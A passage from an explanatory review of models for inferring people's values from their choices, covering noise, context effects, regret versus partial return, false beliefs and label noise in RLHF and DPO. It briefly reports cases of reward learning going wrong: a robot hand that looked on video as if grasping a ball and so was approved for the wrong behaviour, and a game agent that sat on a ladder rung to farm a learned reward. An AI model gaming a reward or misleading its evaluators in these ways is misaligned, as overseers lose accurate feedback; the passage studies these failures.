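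That test is weak because half of all possible results would count as consistent. The two recent studies allowed a more powerful test, since they linked each person's choices to her own valuations. Assuming that preferences and noise are normally distributed, the paper rejects stable preferences in about 80 percent of 84 groups of data. Choices were more risk averse than valuations in about half of the groups and less risk averse in the other half. Choices tended to be more risk averse when people compared a certain amount with a two-outcome gamble, and less so when the gamble had three outcomes. The rejections could also mean that the distributions aren't normal. Either way, an observer shouldn't pool choices and stated prices as if they differed only in how noisy they are.

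### Why equal gaps can produce different error rates

In the Boltzmann and constant-mismatch models, two pairs of options with the same gap have the same mismatch probability. Mezzadri and Woodford (2026), in *Sources of imprecision in integrated value comparisons*, tested this using arithmetic, where the right answer doesn't depend on anyone's tastes. They showed 112 people seven pairs of numbers in quick succession and asked which side had the higher average. Across trials, they changed which numbers appeared together but kept the numbers on each side the same.

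Suppose a shorter version shows 21, 43 and 65 on the left and 20, 40 and 62 on the right. The left number is higher in every pair, and the left side is ahead by 7 in total. If the right side appears as 40, 62 and 20 instead, the left is behind by 19 in each of the first two pairs and ahead by 45 in the third. The total gap is still 7, but it is much harder to see.

Participants were right 74 percent of the time when similar numbers appeared together, but only 52 to 53 percent of the time with the other pairings, barely better than guessing. Showing each pair for 0.9 seconds instead of 0.5 did not significantly change overall accuracy. A model in which each difference counts in proportion to its size, with the same amount of noise for every pairing, fit best for fewer than 10 percent of participants. For about 55 to 60 percent, the best fit was a model that also keeps the noise constant but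 lets large differences count more or less than proportionally.

*Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (Shubatt and Yang, 2024) proposes a measure of how easy two options are to compare. It divides the gap in value between the options by how different they are. When the options have several attributes, you can calculate how different they are by adding up the size of the difference on each attribute, regardless of which option it favours. Three phone plans from the paper illustrate the idea. The last column shows the monthly cost for someone who uses 11.35 gigabytes.

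| Plan | Monthly fee | Price per gigabyte | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $11.00 | $3.45 | $50.16 |
| B | $32.00 | $1.60 | $50.16 |
| C | $10.95 | $4.45 | $61.46 |

Plans A and B each save this person $11.30 compared with C. Plan A costs 5 cents more than C in fees and $11.35 less for data, so the ratio is 11.30 ÷ 11.40, or 0.99. Plan B costs $21.05 more than C in fees and $32.35 less for data, so the ratio is 11.30 ÷ 53.40, or 0.21. A Boltzmann model based on total cost predicts the same error rate for both comparisons. Shubatt and Yang's model predicts more errors when the person chooses between B and C, because they have to weigh a large disadvantage against a larger advantage.

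The researchers tested the measure on gambles, on payments at different dates, and on goods with several attributes whose values they had set. When people answered the same question more than once, they were 15 percentage points more likely to contradict themselves on the hardest comparisons than on the easiest. They also took longer over hard comparisons and felt less sure of their answers. Small gaps in value and differences between people couldn't fully explain these results.

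Comparison difficulty may also explain some of the conflict between choices and stated prices. If someone values a 5 percent chance of $20 using a list of prices from $0 to $20, and finds the gamble hard to compare with the prices, her answer will move towards the middle of the list. She will then seem to give small chances too much weight. Shubatt and Yang reversed the task by asking what chance of winning would make a gamble as good as a guaranteed amount of money. People then seemed to give small chances too little weight and large ones too much. An observer who treated these patterns as part of people's values would therefore draw opposite conclusions from the two tasks.

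### The range of outcomes

Wilcox proposes that people judge a gap in relation to the range of outcomes on offer. His *contextual utility* model divides the utility gap between two gambles by the difference in utility between the best and worst prizes that either gamble could pay. With a Boltzmann curve, this gives

P(better gamble) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β × gap ÷ range)).

The division fixes a problem with models that have constant noise. Suppose Bob and Carla each choose between £50 for certain and an even chance of £100 or nothing. Bob's utility for £x is x^0.5, and Carla's is x^0.2. Carla is more risk averse, so she should take the certain £50 more often.

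| | Bob | Carla |
|---|---|---|
| Utility gap in favour of the £50 | 2.07 | 0.93 |
| Utility range, from nothing to £100 | 10.00 | 2.51 |
| Takes the £50 under the Boltzmann model, β = 1 | 89% | 72% |
| Takes the £50 under contextual utility, β = 5 | 74% | 86% |

The Boltzmann model predicts that Carla will take the certain amount less often than Bob, even though she is more risk-averse. Her utility function gives different amounts of money closer utilities, so the same noise produces more errors. An observer using this model could interpret frequent safe choices as evidence of less risk aversion. Contextual utility removes the effect of these smaller utility differences, so it correctly predicts that Carla will take the certain amount more often than Bob.

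Wilcox compared the models on the choices Hey and Orme had collected. Contextual utility explained these choices better than models with constant noise or varying preferences, and its advantage was greater when predicting choices. These results come from a single data set, and in his abstract Wilcox says only that the model does as well as or better than the others.

### When an added option changes the ranking

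Adding an option can even make people more likely to choose one that was already there. *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model* (De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with invented figures. Offered a trip to Paris or a trip to London, both with free coffee, 70 percent of people choose Paris and 30 percent choose London. When the same London trip without coffee is added as a third option, the share choosing London with coffee rises to 40 percent. Experiments have found this *attraction effect* both in averages across people and in individuals.

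None of the main choice models allows a new option to raise an existing option's share. Under the Boltzmann model, a new option takes a share from every existing one, so London with coffee would fall below 30 percent. Grouping the two London trips, like the red and blue buses, would keep Paris's share from falling but couldn't raise London's. Suppose nobody takes the trip without coffee. With β = 1, an observer who saw only the choices among three trips would estimate the average gap between Paris and London at ln(60/40), or 0.41. Choices between the original two trips would have given ln(70/30), or 0.85.

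The *compromise effect* is a tendency to choose the middle option. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Ugander (2017), in *Comparison-Based Choices*, describe shoppers who can buy a mediocre product for $10, a good one for $15 or an excellent one for $20. They tend to buy the good one. If an outstanding product for $25 replaces the mediocre one, they become more likely to buy the excellent one, which is now the middle option.

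The good and excellent products are available both times, so someone with a fixed ranking would always prefer the same one of the two. Differences in taste don't easily explain the result either. If some shoppers want the cheapest product, they will buy the $15 one when the $10 one is missing, which should make the $15 product more popular in the second case.

### Testing a model with these effects built in

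De Peuter and colleagues build on a cognitive model by Howes and others that explains such effects without assuming that anyone's values change. In this model, a person has a noisy estimate of how good each option is for her and a noisy impression of which option is better on each attribute. She combines these and chooses the option with the highest expected value. London with coffee is clearly better than London without it, and this is evidence that London with coffee is a good option. She has no such evidence for Paris, because it is hard to compare with either London trip.

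Calculating choice probabilities from this model is too slow for practical use, so De Peuter and colleagues trained neural networks to approximate them, calling the result the Computationally Rational Choice Surrogate (CRCS). They compared it with the Boltzmann model, which they call Bradley–Terry regardless of the number of options, and with a variant by Bower and Balzano in which people consider only the attributes that differ most. The strongest competing model was the linear context logit, a Boltzmann model in which the weight on each attribute shifts with the average attributes of the options on offer. It estimates these shifts from data without explaining why they occur. De Peuter and colleagues also combined the linear context logit with CRCS.

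They fitted each model to part of the data and tested it on the rest. The table gives each model's total negative log probability for the test choices, so lower is better.

| What people chose | Boltzmann | Context logit | CRCS | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of three hotels | 573 | 553 | 536 | 536 |
| The more compact of two voting districts | 3,432 | 3,305 | 3,371 | 3,276 |
| One of six hypothetical cars | 7,414 | 7,290 | 7,322 | 7,345 |
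| The best value of three properties | 103,669 | 100,683 | 100,450 | 99,147 |

CRCS beat the Boltzmann model on all four data sets, while Bower and Balzano's variant did no better than the Boltzmann model on any of them. The context logit beat CRCS on voting districts and cars, though the difference on cars was not statistically significant. The combined model did best on districts but worse than CRCS on cars. De Peuter and colleagues suspect that the car data contained too few sets of options to train the networks well. They also think the context logit benefits from letting one attribute affect how much another matters, which CRCS can't do. The hotel and property experiments, where CRCS did well, were designed to produce context effects.

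The voting districts also allowed a test of the inferred values, because small groups of people in the original study had separately ranked six sets of districts by compactness. The values that CRCS inferred from pairwise choices put about 81 percent of pairs in the same order as these rankings, compared with 64 percent for the context logit and 58 percent for the Boltzmann model. On the same data, the context logit predicted choices better than CRCS but estimated people's values less accurately. This may be because its shifting weights can fit patterns in the choices that have little to do with what people value.

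This is the most relevant result for inferring values, but it rests on only six sets of rankings. De Peuter and colleagues report p < 0.001, but their test can't produce a p-value that low from six pairs of results. They probably counted their 25 repetitions of the fitting procedure as separate evidence. The inferred values also matched the rankings only after they restricted the parameters that govern context effects. For CRCS, they did this with a prior based on their own understanding of the model.

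CRCS's advantage in prediction was clearest when data were scarce. In the property experiment, each participant had given between 530 and 1,060 answers. De Peuter and colleagues revealed 25 of these to each model, one at a time, letting the model select the most informative question each time. For 75 participants, CRCS predicted the remaining answers significantly better than the context logit and the Boltzmann model at every step after the start. The context logit can learn some of the same effects, but it needs many more answers.

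CRCS needs a list of attributes for every option, and each trained version works only for choice sets of one size. De Peuter and colleagues note that it could be applied to a language model's answers if someone described each answer by its attributes, but it would then leave out the work of reading and interpreting the text.

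## Experiments on what people compare when they choose

Noise and the other options on offer can make people choose against their preferences. An observer can also misinterpret a choice by being wrong about what the person was comparing. Suppose someone watches two short clips of a robot at work and picks the better one. She might judge what the robot achieved during each clip, how well it acted, or how good its position was at the end. These judgments can favour different clips, so an observer who assumes the wrong one can infer the wrong rewards, even with a perfect model of people's errors.

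### Three ways to score a clip

*Partial return* is the sum of the rewards collected during the clip. Christiano and colleagues used it in their work on Atari games and simulated robots, and most later research has too.

The other two scores also depend on what can happen outside the clip. Write V\*(s) for the value of situation s, meaning the total reward one can expect from then on by acting as well as possible. *Regret* is how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible behaviour. If actions have certain outcomes,

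regret = V\*(start) − (partial return + V\*(end)).

*Bootstrapped return* is the reward so far plus the reward the person expects later:

bootstrapped return = partial return + V(end)

where V is the person's own estimate, which may be wrong. Any of the three can replace desirability in the Boltzmann formula, with a minus sign in front of regret because less is better.

Suppose a delivery van loses 1 point for every street it drives and earns 10 points on arrival. When the van is d streets from its destination, its position is therefore worth 10 − d points. In clip A, the van starts eight streets away and drives two streets towards the destination. In clip B, it starts three streets away, drives one street in the wrong direction and comes back.

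| Score | Clip A | Clip B | Chance of preferring A, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −2 | −2 | 50% |
| Regret | 0 | 2 | 88% |
| Bootstrapped return | 2 | 5 | 5% |

Someone who asks which van was driven better will pick A, while someone who asks which van she would rather be waiting for will pick B. Some pairs of clips can't reveal which score a person uses. If both clips start in the same situation, regret and bootstrapped return rank them the same way, provided that outcomes are certain and the person's estimates are correct. If both end in the same situation, partial return and bootstrapped return rank them the same way.

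Partial return and regret also differ when outcomes depend on luck. For these cases, Knox and colleagues define regret as the sum of V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a) over the steps of the clip, which compares each action's expected result with that of the best action. Suppose a lottery ticket costs 1 and pays 100 one time in a thousand. A clip of someone buying the winning ticket has a partial return of 99, but its regret is 0.9, because buying the ticket was a bad decision. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, depending partly on their training and how the question is presented.

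### The delivery experiment

Knox and colleagues first compared what could be learned from people's preferences if they were based on partial return or on regret. They proved that, with unlimited comparisons, preferences based on regret always identify a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one, but preferences based on partial return sometimes don't.

One reason is that adding the same number to the reward for every step changes the partial returns of equally long clips by the same amount, so preferences between them don't change. If we add 2 to every step of the van's journey, the reward for each street rises from −1 to 1. The preferences stay the same, but a van that maximises this reward will drive around for ever instead of arriving.

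The other problem arises when people never err. Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 0 and a risky one has an equal chance of giving r or −10. The risky action is better on average only when r is above 10. But someone who judges clips by partial return ranks r above 0 and 0 above −10 whether r is 9 or 11, so her choices don't show which action is better. As in Thurstone's method, the onlooker needs inconsistent answers to find out how large the differences are. Someone who judges by regret would reveal the better action even if she never erred, because she prefers clips of that action even when it turns out badly.

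To study how people choose, Knox and colleagues built a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid. The van earned 50 for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and either event ended the game. Each move cost 1 on an ordinary road and 2 on brick, while coins added 1 and roadblocks subtracted 1. The researchers described these rewards to participants as dollars, told them to maximise the van's profit, and let them practise. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move clips. They could pick either clip, call the two the same, or say they couldn't tell. The researchers excluded the "couldn't tell" answers.

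The researchers recruited 143 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They removed 58 for poor scores on a test of the rules and 35 more for preferring a clip in which the van hit a sheep, which left 50 people and 1,812 preferences.

Each model's score is the average negative log probability of the answers, so lower is better. Guessing 50 percent every time scores 0.693. The partial return model scored 0.620 and the regret model scored 0.573, which correspond to typical probabilities of 54 and 56 percent for the answer a person gave. Regret predicted better, but neither model predicted individual answers well. Some of the error was unavoidable, because an answer of "the same" counts as half a vote for each clip and no model can score better than 0.693 on it. Adding a lapse rate improved neither model.

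The researchers also fitted a weight for each part of the regret formula to the data, which lowered the score to 0.548. The table shows these weights scaled so that partial return has a weight of 1.

| | Value of the start | Partial return | Value of the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return model | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Regret model | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bootstrapped return model, with correct values | 0 | 1 | 1 |
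| Fitted to participants | −0.53 | 1 | 0.94 |

Participants clearly considered where the van ended up, which partial return ignores. They gave the starting position about half the weight that regret implies, so their answers fall almost exactly midway between regret and bootstrapped return. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence against partial return than it is for choosing regret over bootstrapped return.

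### The rewards inferred from those preferences

Knox and colleagues then inferred rewards from the preferences and calculated how well a van that maximised the inferred rewards would do by the true rewards. They split the data into parts of equal size to see how the results depended on the number of preferences. With about 180 or more preferences in each part, both models always led to nearly optimal driving, although the regret model usually did slightly better. With about 18 to 90, the regret model led to nearly optimal driving more often. The difference in the van's average reward was statistically significant at every size except the smallest.

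The researchers also tried bootstrapped return, using the correct value of each end position under each reward function they considered. Regret led to nearly optimal driving at least as often as bootstrapped return for every amount of data. When they used the inferred rewards on 100 other maps, regret did better than partial return for some amounts of data and about equally well for the rest.

Partial return would have done far worse in the comparison without a second round of data collection, which the researchers carried out only to help that model. On a scale where 0 is random driving and 1 is optimal, regret scored 0.999 and partial return scored −12.7 with only the first 1,437 preferences. The second round included clips in which the game ended early, so that the van made fewer moves in one clip than in the other. When just those pairs were removed from the full data, partial return's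 score fell back to −12.7. Most of that failure therefore came from the problem of adding a constant to every step's reward, which a researcher can fix by choosing different clips, so the failure is little evidence about what people compare.

The regret model also has drawbacks. The onlooker must work out the best possible behaviour for every candidate reward function, and the model assumes that people can recognise good behaviour when they see it. In simulations, assuming regret when the chooser used partial return did more harm than assuming partial return when the chooser used regret. The human evidence comes from one small game whose rules the researchers had explained to participants, and the researchers deliberately included many pairs on which the two models disagreed. However, as in calibration, they knew which rewards they had asked participants to pursue.

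### Separating goals from beliefs

Regret compares a person's choices with the best behaviour in the real environment, so it can lead a machine to infer the wrong values when the person misunderstands that environment. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of someone who wants a robot to reach treasure quickly. She wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left will reappear on the right, close to the treasure, so she prefers a clip in which the robot heads for the left edge. A machine that assumes she knows the edge is a dead end will infer that she wants the robot to be there.

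Bootstrapped return avoids this mistake by using her choices to estimate both the rewards and her expectations of future reward. It can then assign the left edge a high expected value without also assigning it a high reward. The two affect her choices differently because every situation in a clip contributes its reward, but only the last one contributes its expected value.

1. Compare two clips that end in the same situation. The expected future reward cancels out, so any preference reflects the rewards collected along the way.
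2. Once those rewards are known, compare clips that end in different situations. Whatever preference the rewards don't explain must come from her expectations.

Marklund and Van Roy prove that this separation works under two assumptions. First, a reward function can express how the person ranks whole futures, including uncertain ones. Second, she prefers one clip to another exactly when she prefers the future she imagines following it. She must assume the same behaviour and the same rules of the environment in every future she imagines, and believe that the starting point doesn't affect how often each situation occurs in the long run. Her picture of the future can be completely wrong. Any rewards and expectations that together reproduce all her preferences between clips then include a reward function that ranks whole futures as she does.

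They tested the method on two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a five-by-five grid. One knew that the walls were solid, while the other thought the robot could pass through them and come out on the opposite side. The method recovered the same rewards from both people's choices. Although the grid had only 25 squares, the method needed about 15,000 choices from each person to bring the typical error down to a tenth of the range of rewards. That test left out all pairs of clips that ended on the same square. Learning was faster when they used only such pairs.

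The table gives their conclusions about which assumptions lead to a reward function that matches the person's goals, given unlimited data and a machine with a correct model of the environment.

| What the person really compares | Machine assumes partial return | Machine assumes regret | Machine assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | Not always | Yes |
| Regret, with correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
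| Regret, with false beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | Not always | Not always | Yes |

The bootstrapped-return assumption works whenever either of the other two does, because it includes partial return as the special case in which the person expects nothing from the future. It is therefore the safest of the three when data are plentiful. But the case in the third row could occur, because participants in the delivery game gave some weight to the starting position, and people who judge by regret can also misunderstand their environment. Marklund and Van Roy suggest adding a term for the start of the clip. They tested their model only on simulated people.

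### Mistaking means for ends

A machine that assumes people choose by partial return does not model their expectations, so it treats those expectations as rewards. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) illustrates the problem with Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she likes the taste of vegetables, her assistant should cook them more often, but if she dislikes them and eats them only for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream.

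The paper uses an example with three situations to show that it can be disastrous for a machine to value the steps towards a goal as well as the goal itself. A robot fetches meals for Ana from a stall that rarely opens. While the stall is closed, the robot waits, which has a value of 0 to Ana, and each minute there is a 1 percent chance that it can join the queue. Each minute in the queue has a value of −1 to her. After a minute in the queue, the robot can either collect a meal worth 100 to her, after which the stall closes again, or stay in the queue indefinitely.

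If the robot always collects the meal, each round takes 102 minutes on average and earns 99, or 0.97 a minute. Suppose the robot has learned the right rewards for waiting and for the meal, but estimates that each minute in the queue is worth 5 instead of −1, an error of only 6 when a meal is worth 100. By its own estimate, collecting meals earns 1.03 a minute and staying in the queue earns 5. It therefore queues forever and never brings Ana anything, which is the worst possible result by her values.

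Marklund and colleagues prove that this happens for any fixed degree of mixing between rewards and expected future rewards, however small, if the goal is valuable enough and the opportunities to reach it are rare enough. They also show how ordinary reward learning can produce the mixing. Suppose people judge by bootstrapped return, and each comparison shows two single moves from the same situation. The starting situation contributes equally to both clips, so people's answers depend on how promising the next situation looks. A machine that assumes partial return treats this promise as reward and, with unlimited data, learns the expected future reward exactly, apart from an added constant. In the stall example, the robot would then queue forever whenever a meal is worth more than about 1.01. With longer clips, it would learn a mixture of reward and expected future reward.

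The danger is greatest when people can rarely reach what they want but a machine can easily repeat a step towards it. Marklund and colleagues cite an example from experiments by Ibarz and colleagues with the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The player has to cross a ladder to get a key. A program trained on a learned reward function climbed to the top rung and stayed there, because its learned reward for that position included some of the value of the key.

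The theorem about slight mixing covers only the three-situation example, and the result about learning assumes that people judge by bootstrapped return. If they instead judge by regret with correct beliefs, treating their judgments as rewards preserves the optimal policies in theory. A machine that assumes partial return could therefore do well or very badly, depending on whether people judge by regret or bootstrapped return. In the delivery data, people fall about halfway between the two.

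### Beliefs about what the machine can do

Regret and the correct version of bootstrapped return both assume that the machine will act as well as possible after the clip ends, but a person may expect much less of it. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can drive along the edge of a cliff or take a longer road. The cliff road is better if the car drives perfectly, but not if it sometimes swerves. The paper's choice model therefore replaces the best possible behaviour with the behaviour the person expects from the machine.

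An experiment tested whether such expectations matter by showing people videos from a driving simulator. One group first watched the car drive safely and overtake a slower vehicle. Another saw it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no introductory video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips in which the car drove legally along the same route. In each pair, the car drove faster in one clip, leaving less room for mistakes, and more cautiously in the other.

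The researchers recruited 259 people, of whom 146 passed the attention checks, and randomly dropped a few to leave 46 in each group. People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen the safe car (p = 0.015). The effect was small. If we pick one person at random from each of these two groups, the one who saw the crash is 31 percentage points more likely than the other to be the more cautious. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no introductory video.

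The result shows that a short video can change people's preferences, but the reason is less certain. People who had seen the crash described the car as less capable, but watching a crash might also make someone more cautious about driving in general, whatever they think of this car. The analysis also used only answers in which people said they were extremely confident, so if the videos affected confidence, the groups' answers may not be comparable.

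Dandekar and colleagues argue that raters should ideally have in mind the best behaviour the machine can achieve after training, which may be far from perfect. They simulated raters of a machine that made some of its moves at random. When half its moves were random, raters who knew this produced an average result of −7.36, compared with −8.45 for raters who thought it never moved at random. Correct beliefs gave the best result at three of the four noise levels. At the fourth, where a tenth of the moves were random, assuming a perfect machine worked better.

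### Beliefs about what happened

Raters can also misunderstand the behaviour they are judging. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which people trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. The evaluators watched on video, where the hand sometimes seemed to be holding the ball when it was only in front of it, so their approval rewarded the wrong behaviour. If the system accounted for their belief that the hand had grasped the ball, it could treat their approval as evidence that they value grasping.

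Lang and Forré describe behaviour by a list of features and assume that people assign each feature a fixed value. A rating is then the sum of these values, each multiplied by how strongly the evaluator believes the feature is present. Given these beliefs, the machine can infer the values from the ratings.

One of their examples concerns an evaluator who doesn't notice a security hole in computer code. Suppose she values working code at 2 and a security hole at −5. She misses the hole in a working program, so she rates the program 2. A machine is given the value she places on working code and has to infer how she values security holes. If it assumes she saw the hole, it will infer that she doesn't mind security holes. If it correctly assumes she missed it, the rating gives no information about how she values them, and a reward function that favours security holes would fit her ratings just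 as well as the true one.

Suppose she also rates a second working program, which has an obvious hole, at −3. A machine that is told what she noticed in each case correctly infers that she values a hole at −5. If the machine instead treats both holes as noticed, the two programs have the same features but ratings of 2 and −3. Its best fit is the average rating, −0.5, which implies a value of only −2.5 for a hole. Lang and Forré prove that the values are always recoverable if every combination of features that can occur is a weighted sum of combinations that the evaluator has believed she saw. The evaluator can therefore be wrong about some examples, as long as others reveal how she values what she missed.

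In practice, it is hard to know what an evaluator believes. Lang and Forré show that an approximate model of her beliefs is enough if it can reproduce every pattern of values and ratings that the true model could, and if, under it, the ratings leave no ambiguity about her values. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of large AI models, but they haven't tested this. Their main results also assume that people give exact numerical ratings, which provide far more information than choices between two clips.

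### False beliefs and temptation in the likelihood

The same approach works for a person's own actions. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) built a likelihood for choosers who may have false beliefs and whose plans may change over time. The onlooker estimates these beliefs and biases together with the person's preferences. For example, someone who buys a doughnut because she wrongly thinks the vegetarian café is closed may still prefer the café. An onlooker who assumes she knew it was open would count her choice as evidence against that preference.

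The changing plans come from *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward at a delay of d counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. Suppose k = 1, with d in minutes, and someone values a doughnut at 4 and a meal at the café at 8. The doughnut shop is four minutes away, and the café is two minutes past it. When she sets out, the doughnut is worth 4/5 = 0.8 and the café meal 8/7 ≈ 1.14, so she plans to go to the café. At the door of the doughnut shop, the doughnut is worth 4 and the café meal only 8/3 ≈ 2.67, so she buys the doughnut.

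Evans and colleagues distinguish a *naive* planner, who doesn't foresee that she will change her mind and so walks past the doughnut shop and gives in, from a *sophisticated* planner, who foresees it and may avoid the temptation. If another route reaches the café in eight minutes without passing the shop, the meal is worth 8/9 = 0.89 to the sophisticated planner at the outset. She takes this longer route because she knows she would end up with the doughnut on the direct one, which is worth only 0.8 to her.

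An observer who ignores such planning will misinterpret both walks. The naive walker will seem to prefer doughnuts, and the sophisticated walker will seem to have taken the long route by mistake. If the likelihood includes both kinds of planner, the detour becomes evidence that the sophisticated walker was tempted by the doughnut but wanted the café more. However, a walker who ends up with a doughnut might then have preferred doughnuts, been tempted, or thought the café was closed, and it may take many more observations to tell which.

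Evans and colleagues asked human judges to infer a person's preferences from the same observations their model received. Like the model, the judges explained some choices by systematic departures from optimal behaviour, and the results suggest that they allowed for these departures when inferring preferences. A model that assumes perfect planning with random slips leaves out these explanations.

### People as interpreters of choices

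In *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017) tested more directly whether people interpret choices by inverting a choice model. Participants ranked 47 choices made by other people by how strongly each suggested a preference for a particular item.

A calculation shows why choices of the same item can differ as evidence of its value. Suppose each item is equally likely to be worth 0 or 2 to the chooser, a bundle's value is the sum of its items' values, and the chooser follows the Boltzmann model with β = 1. Before seeing any choice, the onlooker assigns a 50 percent probability to item x being worth 2.

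| Observed choice | Probability that x is worth 2 |
|---|---|
| x and a, instead of b | 62% |
| x, instead of a | 69% |
| x, instead of a and b together | 73% |

Giving up more to get x is stronger evidence of wanting it, but if someone gets something else along with x, the other thing may explain the choice. An observer who only counted how often people took x would treat all three choices alike.

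Participants' rankings of the 47 choices agreed well with the predictions of an inverted choice model. In a later experiment, Jern and colleagues found that participants expected choosers to maximise utility with some noise, as the Boltzmann model assumes. People therefore seem to use something like Bayes' rule with a choice model when they interpret one another's behaviour, at least in simple tasks with explicit options.

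The agreement shows that the model describes the judges well, but the judges may be wrong about the chooser. For instance, if a model and a human judge both assume that Freedman and colleagues' shopper saw the cheaper peanuts, both will infer that she prefers the expensive ones. Likewise, the evaluators who thought the robot hand was holding the ball would agree with a model that made the same mistake. Asking more judges wouldn't correct an error they all share.

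To check an inference about a chooser's values, researchers need evidence of those values that doesn't come from interpreting the same choices. Knox and colleagues had such evidence because they had told participants which rewards to pursue. Agreement with human judges can instead help researchers spell out the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann call for. A model that reproduces people's judgments may have captured some of their shared assumptions, but those assumptions may not be true of the chooser.

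## Evidence from preference data for language models

Developers of language models use very large numbers of comparisons between answers to infer what people want, usually without separate evidence of what the raters value. The results therefore depend on how the Bradley–Terry model treats judgments that don't reflect those values.

### From comparisons to a trained model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer first fits a *reward model*, a network that gives each answer a score. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded judgments likely. The loss for each judgment is −ln p, where

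p = 1/(1 + exp(−Δ))

and Δ is the winning answer's score minus the losing answer's. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) skips the reward model. If the penalty has strength τ, the best language model gives each answer its original probability multiplied by exp(score/τ), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Rearranging this gives

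score = τ × ln(new probability ÷ original probability) + a constant

where the constant is the same for every answer to a given prompt. It therefore cancels out of Δ, and the developer can put the formula into the Bradley–Terry likelihood and adjust the language model itself. Suppose τ = 0.1 and the model should represent a 90 percent preference, which is a gap of 2.2. Training must then raise the odds of the winning answer over the losing one by a factor of 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion. That is less extreme than it sounds, because an answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of perhaps hundreds of words.

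*DPO Unchained* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that losses like DPO's are compatible with a broad class of choice models, including some in which people may decline to choose. A developer can therefore use DPO without assuming Bradley–Terry, but still needs some choice model to interpret the fitted scores as people's values.

When a pair has only one judgment, the loss −ln p keeps falling as the gap Δ grows, however large it gets. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes an alternative to DPO that avoids this by using the squared loss (Δ − 1)², which is smallest when the gap is 1 for every pair.

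### Three ways to allow for wrong labels

Some recorded judgments, or *labels*, are wrong because a rater misread an answer or clicked the wrong button. The usual model of these errors assumes that each label has the same probability ε of being reversed, however far apart the two answers are. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) compares three losses based on this assumption.

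The *mixture likelihood* includes the reversals in the choice model:

−ln((1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)).

This is the Boltzmann model with a lapse rate of λ = 2ε, so the 10 percent rate that Christiano and colleagues assumed corresponds to ε = 0.05.

*Label smoothing* treats each label as a split vote, with a share ε going to the losing answer:

−(1 − ε) ln p − ε ln(1 − p).

The *corrected loss* of robust DPO subtracts the second term instead of adding it:

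(−(1 − ε) ln p + ε ln(1 − p)) ÷ (1 − 2ε).

Averaged over random reversals, this equals the ordinary loss on the correct labels.

The table compares the losses at ε = 0.1. The "pull" is how strongly one label pushes the fitted gap towards the answer marked as better. A negative gap means the fitted scores rank the two answers in the opposite order to the label. The last column gives the fitted gap for a single pair whose true gap is 4, after a large number of labels, a tenth of them reversed.

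| Loss | Pull at a fitted gap of −10 | Pull at 0 | Pull at +10 | Best gap for a single label | Fitted gap when the true gap is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | Infinite | 2.05 |
| Smoothed | 0.90 | 0.40 | −0.10 | 2.2 | 1.44 |
| Corrected | 1.13 | 0.63 | 0.13 | Infinite | 4.00 |
| Mixture | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.00 | Infinite | 4.00 |

Smoothing prevents infinite gaps by making the best gap for a single label ln((1 − ε)/ε), or about 2.2 when ε = 0.1, whether the winning answer is slightly or far better. But when a pair has many labels, reversals among them already make the gap look smaller than it is, and smoothing shrinks it further.

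The mixture likelihood and the corrected loss both recover the true gap if ε is right. A label that contradicts a large fitted gap has almost no effect on the fit under the mixture likelihood, but under the corrected loss it has more influence than under the ordinary loss, and correct labels have to outweigh it. Chowdhury and colleagues call the mixture likelihood biased because its average over reversals differs from the ordinary loss on correct labels. That difference doesn't bias the fitted gap, as the last column shows.

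They also prove a bound on the corrected loss's estimation error that is proportional to 1/(1 − 2ε). Reaching a given accuracy therefore takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons as with correct labels, which is 1.6 times as many at ε = 0.1 and 25 times at ε = 0.4.

The developer also has to choose ε. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends values from 0.05 to 0.2. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that 20 to 40 percent of pairs in modern datasets may be corrupted or inconsistent. These figures don't measure quite the same thing, because raters who want different things can give inconsistent labels without making mistakes.

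Cao and colleagues use the mixture likelihood to estimate each rater's reliability along with the language model. Suppose the current model gives a label a 20 percent chance of being right before considering who gave it. That chance rises to 69 percent if the rater is 90 percent reliable, and the label changes the model substantially. It rises only to 27 percent if the rater is 60 percent reliable, and the label hardly changes the model. They prove that this procedure finds the raters' true reliabilities if the model's preference probabilities are already correct. If those probabilities are wrong, unusual tastes can again be confused with carelessness.

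### Tests with reversed labels

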